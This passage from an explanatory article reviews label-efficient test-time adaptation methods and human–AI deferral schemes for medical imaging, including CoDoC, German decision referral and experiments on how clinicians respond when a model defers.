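### How WISE-ATTA spends its labels

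SimATTA, EATTA and CPATTA normally request labels for every batch. Huzaifa and colleagues designed WISE-ATTA for smaller labeling budgets, so it first determines whether to request any labels for a batch.

The system scores a batch by counting the images whose prediction entropy is below 0.4 × ln *C*, where *C* is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 2.76, the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over about 16 labels. An image can therefore count as "confident" when the prediction is very uncertain.

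The system then compares the score with those of up to 250 recent batches. If the budget is one label for every two batches, it requests a label when the score is in the top half. A pacing rule adjusts that share by the difference between the planned and actual number of labels so far, divided by 50. For example, if the system has used 55 labels after 100 batches instead of the planned 50, the share falls from 50% to 40%. If it is more than one label behind the plan, it requests one regardless of the score. The system can therefore use labels early, but it can't save many for a later shift.

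To choose an image from the batch, WISE-ATTA keeps a second copy of the model as a running average. After each batch, each parameter in the copy is updated to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the current model's value. For each image, the system measures the distance between the two models' predictions as the square root of the summed squared differences in probability. If both models give an image probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is zero. If the running average gives another image 0.4 and 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.42. The system selects the second image for human feedback, although both models' predictions are more uncertain for the first.

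The label then changes only the network's final layer, while the entropy loss adjusts the normalization layers. When Huzaifa and colleagues let a single label change deeper layers, the results often got worse.

WISE-ATTA asks for labels during batches where the model is doing comparatively well, even though other batches probably contain more errors. The reasoning is that a label produces a noisy, unreliable update when most predictions are unsettled. The measured benefit is small. Huzaifa and colleagues compared three ways of timing the labels on ImageNet-K, a collection of 50,000 sketches in 1,000 classes, with an average of one label for every two batches and the same rule for choosing images. The error rate was 58.6% with even spacing, 58.3% with random timing and 58.0% with WISE-ATTA's timing.

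### How much the labels gain

WISE-ATTA's summary table lists error rates on ImageNet-K of 57.2% for WISE-ATTA with at most half a label per batch and 58.0% for EATTA with one label. In the detailed results, however, WISE-ATTA has an error rate of 57.2% with one label per batch and 58.0% with half a label, while EATTA has 58.2% with one. The summary table's 58.0% for EATTA matches EATTA's average over three collections rather than its ImageNet-K result.

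The table below uses the detailed results, all for the same type of network (ViT-B/16). ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that models find hard. The figures for the unadapted network come from Wang and Ding.

| Error rate | Labels per batch of 64 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-K | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 56.0% | 70.6% | 79.2% |
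| Tent | 0 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 77.4% |
| ETA | 0 | 48.8% | 59.4% | 75.9% |
| EATTA | 1 | 44.3% | 58.2% | 71.5% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 44.2% | 58.0% | 70.6% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 42.6% | 57.2% | 69.9% |

Half a label per batch lowered WISE-ATTA's error rate on ImageNet-K from 66.8% to 58.0%. ETA, a label-free method that skips unreliable predictions when it updates the model, reached 59.4%, only 1.4 points higher. On each of the other collections, WISE-ATTA with labels beat ETA by about 5 points. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, WISE-ATTA with half a label per batch did no better on ImageNet-K than ETA, which had an error rate of 64.3%.

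Half a label per batch is about 390 labels for the 50,000 sketches. Simply replacing the model's answers on those images would have corrected at most 390 errors. A gain of 1.4 points means about 700 fewer errors, and a gain of 8.8 points means about 4,400. Teaching the model can therefore reduce errors more per label than replacing its answers, if many later cases share the same problem.

The adapted model still got about 58% of the sketches wrong. A medical model in use might get 5% or 15% of its cases wrong, so these benchmarks are little guide to how a few labels would affect it.

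### Late answers and stored cases

These results are for labels that arrive immediately. Huzaifa and colleagues also tested delays, with half a label per batch. On ImageNet-K, a delay of 50 batches raised the ViT network's error rate from 58.0% to 67.9%, slightly worse than using no labels. A delay of 200 batches raised it to 93.0%, far worse than leaving the network alone. ResNet-50's error rate rose much less, from 64.6% to 66.2%. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that late labels do harm when the model has changed a lot since the system requested them.

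Fifty batches contain 3,200 images. A hospital that reads 400 scans a day would take eight days to get through that many, and a biopsy result could easily take as long.

*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* avoids the problem by leaving the network unchanged. Its method, ACTOR, stores labelled images. When the model is uncertain about a new image, ACTOR finds the two most similar stored images. If both have the same label and their average similarity to the new image is high enough (0.85 in most tests, where identical representations score 1), ACTOR replaces the model's answer with that label. Otherwise, while the label budget lasts, it keeps the model's answer and requests a label for later use. Once the budget runs out, if the two stored images fail the test, ACTOR uses the label of the nearest one, provided that it is among the model's five most likely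 labels.

Requiring agreement and similarity prevents many bad corrections. In a test on five image collections, ACTOR raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 69.5%, and 5.3% of its replacements turned a right answer into a wrong one. A majority vote of the five nearest stored images, without these conditions, reached 67.2% accuracy, and 13.7% of its replacements made a right answer wrong. Retraining on the same labels can be riskier than storing them. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP was 58.5% accurate without help, 60.5% with ACTOR and 56.2% with a method that repeatedly retrained the model's text prompts on the stored labels.

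Delays did less damage to ACTOR. Delaying each label by 1,000 images made little difference on the 50,000 sketches. On about 2,000 texture images, long delays reduced accuracy from 46% to 42%, because half the images had gone by before the first label could help. Even then, ACTOR did no worse than the label-free method it was assisting.

ACTOR uses human labels for up to 10% of all images, a much larger share than WISE-ATTA, and its gains varied widely. It raised CLIP's accuracy from 44.1% to 50.3% on the sketches and from 44.3% to 80.6% on a collection of satellite images. If the labels had only replaced the model's answers on the labelled images, accuracy could have risen by at most 10 points, so the satellite labels also improved the answers on many other images. The satellite images fall into just ten classes, so a stored example is often relevant again, which is rarely the case among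 sketches of 1,000 kinds of object. Replacing the model's answers on a random tenth of the sketches would have gained about 5.6 points, nearly as much as ACTOR's 6.2. A hospital with similarly varied cases may do just as well to use human answers directly, if it can get them in time.

### Answers other than a label

A reviewer can sometimes tell that a prediction is wrong without knowing the correct label. Lee and colleagues' method, BiTTA, only asks reviewers whether a prediction is right or wrong, and it does so for the three least confident predictions in each batch of 64. A "right" answer raises the probability of the predicted label, and a "wrong" answer lowers it. BiTTA also reinforces predictions on unlabelled images if they stay the same when it switches off random parts of the network.

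On small, corrupted photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 57.2% without adaptation and 78.4% after recomputing the normalization statistics. BiTTA's self-reinforcement reached 82.6% without human answers and 87.2% with them. Human answers without self-reinforcement reached 58.9%. The answers helped correct what the model learned from unlabelled images but could not replace that learning.

Lee and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment to show that such answers take little effort. People took 11.7 seconds to pick one of 50 classes, with an error rate of 12.7%, and 1.6 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question, with an error rate of 0.8%. But that question was whether two photographs showed the same kind of thing. A radiologist who confirms a diagnosis still has to read the scan, so she may save little time, and seeing the model's answer first may influence hers. An answer of "wrong" is also less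 informative when there are more possible diagnoses, since it identifies the right one if there are two but leaves 99 candidates if there are 100.

People can also describe a whole class of errors in words. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) shows a user images that a model classified correctly next to ones it got wrong, and the user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then finds the images that match the phrase, and the system reweights the training images and retrains the model. For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs of a seabird show water in the background. Giving each of the other 50 photographs 19 times the weight makes the two groups count equally, so water stops being a useful shortcut.

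Twenty-six people without expertise in machine learning tried Clarify. Within a few minutes they could describe the model's consistent errors, and retraining on their descriptions raised accuracy on the worst-performing groups of images by an average of 17.1%. In a separate test on ImageNet, an expert found 31 groups of images that the model handled badly. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2%.

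One phrase can replace many labels, but only if a person can see what the errors have in common and CLIP can recognize it. Such a phrase would probably not have helped in Aberdeen, where the radiologists' own recall rates barely changed after the upgrade.

A physician can instead mark the part of an image that matters. *MEDebiaser* (2025), a system for medical images that may show several conditions at once, shows physicians the regions behind the model's predictions and lets them correct those regions. Training then penalizes attention to the wrong region as well as wrong predictions. This can expose problems that checking labels would not, as a model may reach the right diagnosis by relying on a mark left by the scanner. However, drawing a region takes more work than naming a disease, and some diseases have no clear boundary.

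### From everyday photographs to patients

None of the tests of SimATTA, EATTA, CPATTA, WISE-ATTA, ACTOR or BiTTA described above used medical images. The "human" answers came from the datasets' own labels, so they were almost always right and cost nothing. One BiTTA test reversed some answers at random, and BiTTA still outperformed SimATTA, but real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The ACTOR paper warns that unreliable labels could weaken the method, because a stored mistake can affect every similar case that follows.

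According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), most research on test-time adaptation concerns changes in how inputs look, such as noise, new sensors or a new style. In medical screening, the frequency of the disease can change as well. Screening found cancer in about 0.7% of women in the Aberdeen test set. At that rate, about two thirds of batches of 64 women would contain no cancer. Sharpening the predictions on these batches would mostly teach a model to predict "healthy", and a human label from one of them would also be "healthy".

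Continual updating also interferes with the other uses of human answers. Sharpening raises confidence, including on wrong answers, so a router with a fixed threshold may send fewer cases to people as the model adapts. If the parameters change after every batch, 100 random checks spread over a month measure the average accuracy of many different models, and the hospital would not know the error rate of the one it is using today.

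The slower repairs to Mia's threshold and Gurram's small model avoided this problem because each left a fixed model that people could test before using it.

### Labels that the model has influenced

A model's prediction can change the right answer in a hospital, though not in the photograph benchmarks. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam and colleagues warned that a model can deteriorate if developers update it with data that its own predictions have shaped.

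Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients and 12 of them have sepsis, which is roughly the share of alerts that were correct in Michigan. If doctors trust the alerts and record sepsis in a quarter of the other 88 patients, the records will show 34 cases. A model retrained on these records would estimate the risk for such patients at 34% instead of 12%, and would raise more alerts. Its measured accuracy would also improve, because the false cases would count as correct predictions.

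Good care can also distort the data in the opposite direction. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never deteriorates, the record may show no sepsis. Retraining on that record would then teach the model that similar patients are safe, and it might not flag the next patient who needs treatment.

A reviewer who judges the case without seeing the model's output can prevent the first kind of distortion but not the second, because the treatment has changed what happened to the patient. To estimate what would have happened without the alert, a hospital needs some comparable patients whose doctors did not see the score, as in a silent trial. Withholding the scores of a model that clearly helps would be hard to justify, so the best time to collect such cases is before the hospital starts acting on the alerts. This second distortion may already affect Epic's newer sepsis model, since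 the local records it trains on can include patients who received tests and antibiotics after an alert from the older version.

### Changing a model after approval

Regulators allow approved medical models to change, but they expect the manufacturer to explain in advance how they will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024. In these plans, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include automatic updates.

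The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. A high-risk system that keeps learning in use does not need a new conformity assessment for changes the provider specified at the initial assessment. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, the kind of loop Adam and colleagues describe.

A new threshold for each version of a scanner's software would fit such a plan well, because the manufacturer can state the procedure, the number of local cases and the accuracy the new threshold must reach. WISE-ATTA would be much harder to fit in because it changes the model after every batch, and the result depends on which images arrive and in what order, so there is no finished version to test. ACTOR leaves the network fixed, but its stored cases still change the answers patients receive.

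A hospital could avoid much of this difficulty by updating in steps. It would collect labels for some weeks while the model stays fixed, train a new version separately, and compare the two on a random sample of recent cases held out of training. This is slower than test-time adaptation, but late labels do no harm, and the hospital can keep the old version if the new one is worse.

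## Replays of recorded medical decisions

The adaptation experiments used the datasets' own labels in place of people's answers. Real clinicians make mistakes, and hospital archives contain the data to check whether a router would send them the right cases. A researcher takes old cases with known outcomes, runs the model on each one, looks up the clinician's original decision, and applies a routing rule. The researcher uses the clinician's decision for cases the rule defers and the model's answer for the rest. Comparing these answers with the outcomes gives the accuracy the combination would have had.

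A replay can test hundreds of routing rules on one archive without putting any patient at risk. In the best-known examples, the model and clinician together beat either one alone, usually by a few percentage points. But those clinicians read the full mix of cases without a router, and the results depend on the assumption that they would have given the same opinions if a router had selected their cases.

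### How CoDoC chooses between model and clinician

Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It is added to a finished diagnostic model without changing the model. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) lists three inputs for each training case: the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC does not use the image itself.

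The diagnostic model answers "disease" when its score reaches a fixed threshold. CoDoC learns for which scores that answer is better than the clinician's. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* paper, sort the training cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. They then estimate how common each score is in each group. Below the threshold, where the model answers "healthy", deferring is better if

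λ × (share of all sick patients who have this score and whom the clinician caught) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom she wrongly flagged).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. Above the threshold, deferring to the clinician is better if the healthy patients she would clear outweigh the sick ones she would miss.

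In an invented example, an archive has 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and λ is 0.5. Ten of the women with cancer and 800 of the healthy women have scores between 0.2 and 0.3, where the model answers "healthy". The radiologist caught six of those cancers and wrongly recalled 40 of the healthy women. Deferring to her in this range catches another 3% of all cancers and recalls another 0.4% of healthy women, so CoDoC defers. Two women with cancer and 7,000 healthy women have scores below 0.1. The radiologist caught one of those cancers and recalled 140 of the healthy women. Deferring here would catch another 0.5% of all cancers but recall another 1.4% of healthy women, so CoDoC keeps the model's answer. Usually, CoDoC sends a middle band of scores to the clinician and uses the model's answer at both ends.

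Few cancers fall in any narrow range of scores, so the raw counts are erratic, and many pairs of cut-offs fit them equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before comparing them, and a separate set of cases determines how much smoothing to use.

Dvijotham and Cemgil say that training typically takes a few hundred examples. The UK version used 12,169 screening cases for training, though only 243 were cancers, and another 48,586 to choose among candidate versions.

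### CoDoC's results

The UK test covered 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. UK centres use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a third opinion, called arbitration, may settle disagreements. All the sensitivities in the table are low because the long follow-up includes cancers that appeared after the screening.

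| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to the first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

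The main reported result is 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate, with 66% less work for clinicians. The preprint's table implies a slightly smaller reduction in false positives, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, or about a fifth. The reduction in work, about 1.4 fewer human readings per woman, is larger and less sensitive to rounding.

Deferring only to the first reader took 0.15 human readings per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version as more accurate than the historical double reading. Its specificity was slightly higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Their tests for "no worse" allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, which is generous when the loss is a missed cancer.

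On one US dataset, CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test set had only about 30 cancers.

The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and the task was to decide who should have a sputum test. Dvijotham and colleagues attached CoDoC to five commercial models. For three of them, it reduced false positives by 5–15% at the same false-negative rate. For the other two, no rule based on the model's score could have significantly improved the results, so a hospital can't assume a router will help with the product it has bought.

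### What followed CoDoC

Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical", and Google's later work in British screening used its mammography model as an independent reader instead. But *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of rule to liver fibrosis, or scarring, which doctors grade in five stages. It measured accuracy with the Obuchowski index, a version of the AUC for ordered stages.

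| | Model alone | Radiologists' reports | Combination | Cases left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital as the training data (192 patients) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 81.3% |
| Outside hospital 1 (99 patients) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 73.7% |
| Outside hospital 2 (50 patients) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 92.0% |

The router picked its cases fairly well. It deferred 66 patients across the three hospitals, and for 45 of them the report was right or closer to the tissue result than the model was. The gain in accuracy is still tiny, so the main benefit would be the readings saved. The results at the two outside hospitals also depend on test-time adaptation without labels. Before Zheng and colleagues added it, the model scored only 0.81 and 0.73 there.

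### Decision referral in German breast screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), published a year before CoDoC, replayed a similar scheme, called decision referral, on German mammograms. Vara, which developed the model, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

The scheme uses two cut-offs on the model's score. Exams below the lower one count as normal, exams above the upper one trigger a warning called the safety net, and the radiologist alone decides on exams in between. In the main configuration, the researchers used separate validation data to choose cut-offs so that 97% of cancers scored above the lower one and 98% of normal exams scored below the upper one. They then tested the scheme on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data,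 and weighted the results to match the usual frequency of cancer.

| Two new sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but adding it improved both because it decided only the exams on which it was confident, and it ranked cancers above normal exams better than the radiologists did on those exams, with an AUC of 0.982. It also correctly released 63.0% of all exams as normal. Among other cut-offs, one pair released 73.8% of exams with a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 95.9%, while another released 44.5% with a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 91.0%.

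The improvement held at both new sites and on machines from three manufacturers, which is better evidence against brittleness than most replays offer. However, Leibig and colleagues' tests excluded the 12.3% of images that came from less common makes of machine.

The archive also contained only cancers that the screening programme had found, so two radiologists together had a sensitivity of 100% by construction. The 87.2% is the share of these cancers that one radiologist found, and it can't be compared with the 67.6% in the CoDoC study. Cancers that both radiologists had missed were not in the data, so the model's score didn't reflect whether it would have caught them.

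*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how German screening centres later used AI in routine practice, including for decision referral. The two replays are now mainly of historical interest. Their models date from 2022 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current products, but the method has changed less.

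### A radiologist who sees the model's output

In CoDoC, the clinician decides a deferred case without the model's help. Sun and colleagues tested a router that can also send a case to a radiologist along with the model's output. They used Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays for which up to ten radiologists had recorded their opinions both with and without the model's help. They counted each of 14 diseases on each X-ray as a separate case.

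| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Model alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists shown the model's output | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral (model or unaided radiologist) | 92.0% |
| Deferral with the additional option | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral was no better than using the model for every case. The additional option raised accuracy by 5.5 points, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist. This gain is surprisingly large, given that the added reader is barely better than the others.

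The router achieved the same 97.5% when its only input was the name of the disease. Such a router makes the same choice for a given disease on every X-ray; for example, it might always leave an enlarged heart to the model and always send a fracture to a radiologist. It can learn which reader suits which disease, but not which images are hard. Adding the model's output to the disease name did not help, and adding information from the image made the results worse.

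If a router defers the same diseases on every X-ray, a 38.2% deferral rate reduces the number of questions a radiologist answers about each image from 14 to between five and six, but she still has to open every image.

The poor result for ordinary deferral may also understate how well it can work. The model beat the unaided radiologists on some diseases, most clearly on fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and fractures. Since the model and the radiologists had almost equal overall accuracy, the radiologists must have been better on others. Assigning each disease to whichever was better at it should therefore have given an accuracy above 92.0%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the router overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. If so, the gap between 92.0% and 97.5% is partly due to poor training of the router. The surrogate losses from the theory of deferral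 also did poorly, reaching at most 94.4% with the additional option.

Another difficulty is that different radiologists had read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled their opinions into one composite reader. Pooling usually cancels some individual mistakes, so the composite may make fewer errors than the actual radiologists to whom a hospital would send cases.

The researchers repeated the test on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Ordinary deferral reached 95.0% on CheXpert and 95.3% on VinDr-CXR, while the additional option reached 98.8% and 96.9%. These collections include real radiologists' readings, but none made with a model's help. The researchers simulated both the model and the aided radiologist by flipping correct labels at rates that depended on the disease. A router given the disease was therefore likely to find this built-in pattern. Ordinary deferral did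 beat every individual reader on these collections, which is consistent with the suspicion that it had too little data on Collab-CXR.

A hospital with records of aided and unaided readings may not need a router, because it could use them to decide for each disease whether to show radiologists the model's output.

### Deferring part of an image

When a model outlines an organ or a tumour, the outline may be mostly right but wrong along one stretch of the border. In *DeferredSeg*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a router that decides for each pixel whether to use the model's outline or a clinician's. Their replay used outlines that clinicians had already drawn. The table shows overlap with a reference outline, from 0 to 1, with one clinician available.

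| | Model alone | With deferral | Pixels deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.832 | 0.867 | 1.27% |
| Prostate | 0.948 | 0.967 | 1.28% |
| Kidney | 0.907 | 0.945 | 3.22% |
| Liver | 0.931 | 0.936 | 1.63% |
| Optic nerve area of the retina | 0.968 | 0.974 | 1.98% |

The gains are considerable for the brain and the kidney, given how few pixels went to the clinician. Learned routing also worked better than deferring the patches on which the model was least certain. With the same clinician and the same number of deferred pixels, deferring by uncertainty scored 0.821 on the brain, slightly worse than the model alone.

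For the kidney, liver and retina, the reference outline was a consensus that included the drawing of the clinician being deferred to, which favours deferral. The brain and prostate results avoid this bias because their reference outlines came from other clinicians, but those collections have only 39 and 55 images.

Tian and colleagues also tested simulated clinicians and found much larger gains. On liver tumours, overlap rose from 0.592 to 0.910 with 0.48% of pixels deferred. The tasks differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason to discount deferral results that rest on simulated clinicians.

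Correcting fewer pixels may not reduce the work proportionally, because a clinician has to look at the surrounding anatomy to correct a border. The recorded outlines came from people who had drawn the whole organ, and Tian and colleagues did not measure how long partial corrections would take.

### Differences between groups of patients

A router can also treat groups of patients unequally, for instance if the model is less accurate for one sex and the router doesn't send enough of those patients' cases to people. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each group and a router that can use these models, a clinician or a combination. Once in use, the router does not need to know a patient's group.

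They compared methods by AUC, averaged over every division of work between people and models. On skin images, their method scored 97.6 out of 100, compared with 94.6 for LECODU, an earlier method that ignores groups. On mammograms, the scores were 92.9 and 92.1. Their method also led on a second measure, which subtracts a penalty for differences between groups, but mostly because its overall accuracy was higher. On the skin images, its penalty was 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 for LECODU, so the difference between men and women was, if anything, slightly larger with their method.

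The clinicians in this study were simulated, so it was not a full replay of recorded decisions. Zhang and colleagues generated the clinicians' mistakes by flipping correct labels at random, for example in 2% of skin cases. Random mistakes are much easier for a combined system to correct than real ones, which tend to occur on difficult images. On mammograms, the researchers set the simulated clinician's accuracy at 92% for women up to 55 and 98% for older women, so they chose the human accuracy gap themselves. We do not yet know whether routing narrows real differences between groups.

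### What the archive does not contain

A replay can only test a router on the machines and patients of the archive's time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model on archived screens and then in live use. On 115,973 screens from 2015–2016 at five British services, it would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. In 2023 they ran it at 12 London sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service, where the first readers recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they recalled 5.3%.

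The model still ranked the women about as well as before, but its threshold for recalling them was no longer right. After the researchers reset it, the recall rates were 6.7% and 10%. In the old data, the model had already recalled more women on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Aberdeen, than on an older Hologic machine (10.9% compared with 6.3%). But the newer machine had produced only 4,692 of those screens, too few to affect the average much. Kelly and colleagues attribute the jump to changes between 2016 and 2023, which may have included newer equipment.

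A router with two cut-offs is vulnerable to the same problem. A general rise in scores, as in Aberdeen, would add to the radiologists' work, but a general fall would be more dangerous because some cancers would score below the lower cut-off and no one would look at them. The replay can't show either change, because its cut-offs and test cases come from the same period or from similar machines.

Routing also changes what clinicians see. If 7 in 1,000 women have cancer and a model releases 63% of exams, including 3% of the cancers, then about 18 in 1,000 of the remaining women have cancer, and most of the easy normal exams are gone. The radiologists whose decisions were recorded never read such a mix of exams. They might be more alert because cancers turn up more often, or they might tire faster and recall more women. In the German simulation, the referred exams had roughly the usual share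 of cancers because the model also decided the most suspicious exams. In the product that Leibig and colleagues proposed, radiologists would read the most suspicious exams too.

Replays also have no record of what an arbitrator would have decided in cases that never went to arbitration, so any estimate of the final result needs an assumption about those decisions. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* replaced one of the two readers with a model in a replay of 275,900 cases. Human workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%, but the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

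The most basic assumption of these replays is that clinicians would make the same decisions if they knew a model had declined to answer. Clinicians in an archive did not know this. A radiologist who does may look harder, or may suspect disease simply because the case reached her. Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption by telling clinicians that the model was deferring to them.

People may also respond to the answers that the model does give. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer, including a prefilled normal report for a woman with cancer. They argue that human correction of such errors could only improve the results, but a radiologist can also overrule a correct answer, for example by dismissing a justified warning. The opposite risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Comparison of AI-integrated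 pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* included automation bias in simulations of five ways to use a model in Australian screening. Using the model as a second reader or as a filter for confident cases improved sensitivity by 1.9–2.5%. Researchers would have to observe people at work to learn how strong automation bias is, because a simulation can only show how much damage an assumed degree of bias would do.

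## Experiments on how people respond when a model defers

Replays are based on the assumption that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would without a model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment led from the University of Michigan. The assumption held fairly well for the number of correct diagnoses, but clinicians who knew the model had deferred left more patients without a treatment they needed.

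### The Michigan experiment

The researchers recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states and wrote up the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. In an online survey, each clinician reviewed nine of the cases, rated how likely each condition was, and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

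Clinicians saw the first three cases without a model's scores. In the other six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100, and three of these cases included at least one score that was likely to mislead. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition.

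The researchers, who knew the diagnoses, chose which scores to hide by hand instead of using a router. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, about 90% of them wrong. The 107 scores that stayed visible were about 91% accurate. The experiment therefore isolates how people behave when the selection is nearly perfect. Real routers are much less precise, so it can't show how well a complete system would work.

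| On the 28 selected conditions | No model | Scores shown | Scores replaced by a deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its unaided level. Missed diagnoses were still more common than without a model (46% compared with 39%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Missed treatments also rose, and that increase was significant. Hiding the misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones, which may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

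The finding on missed treatments is weaker than the one on accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but a revised version of the paper, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, gave treatment the most prominence. Participants also always saw the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain some of the extra misses. That seems unlikely, because on the 107 conditions with visible scores, treatment accuracy in the deferral group rose from 76% without the model to 83% with it.

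When the two sets of conditions are weighted by their number, overall treatment accuracy was roughly 73% without a model, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. Deferral's entire gain over unaided work came from the conditions with visible scores.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a "no", even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. Availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily, may also have contributed, since a screen that shows a score for heart failure but none for pneumonia makes heart failure easier to think of. Finally, the clinicians may have needed more training with the tool. Among the 181 who had never used decision-support software in their practice, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points under deferral, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced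 users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the experiment to compare these groups.

### What reviewers of wildlife photographs were told

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message made people more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people, recruited online, whether there was an animal in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that the router would have deferred, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. The participants did not know this. The information shown beside each photograph varied at random.

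| Information beside the photograph | Reviewers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model's output | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56% (calculated) |
| Both | about 59% (calculated) |

The deferral message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think people took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder.

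Seeing the model's prediction did more harm than good. It raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. People and the model tended to struggle with the same photographs. Without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly but only 50.5% of the others, which is no better than guessing. Correct predictions therefore often matched what people already thought, while people saw wrong predictions when they were unsure. They were also more likely to follow the model when they were less confident.

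The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their different results. People reviewing a deferred photograph answered one question and saw no other output from the model. In Michigan, the deferral message appeared next to scores for other conditions, so a clinician could read meaning into the missing score. Bondi and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which can improve even if people miss more animals. They repeated the test with two experts on the Serengeti images, who also did better with the deferral message. But they doubt that the pattern will carry over to other data and kinds of reviewer, so a hospital would have to test its own message on its own staff.

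### Following wrong advice

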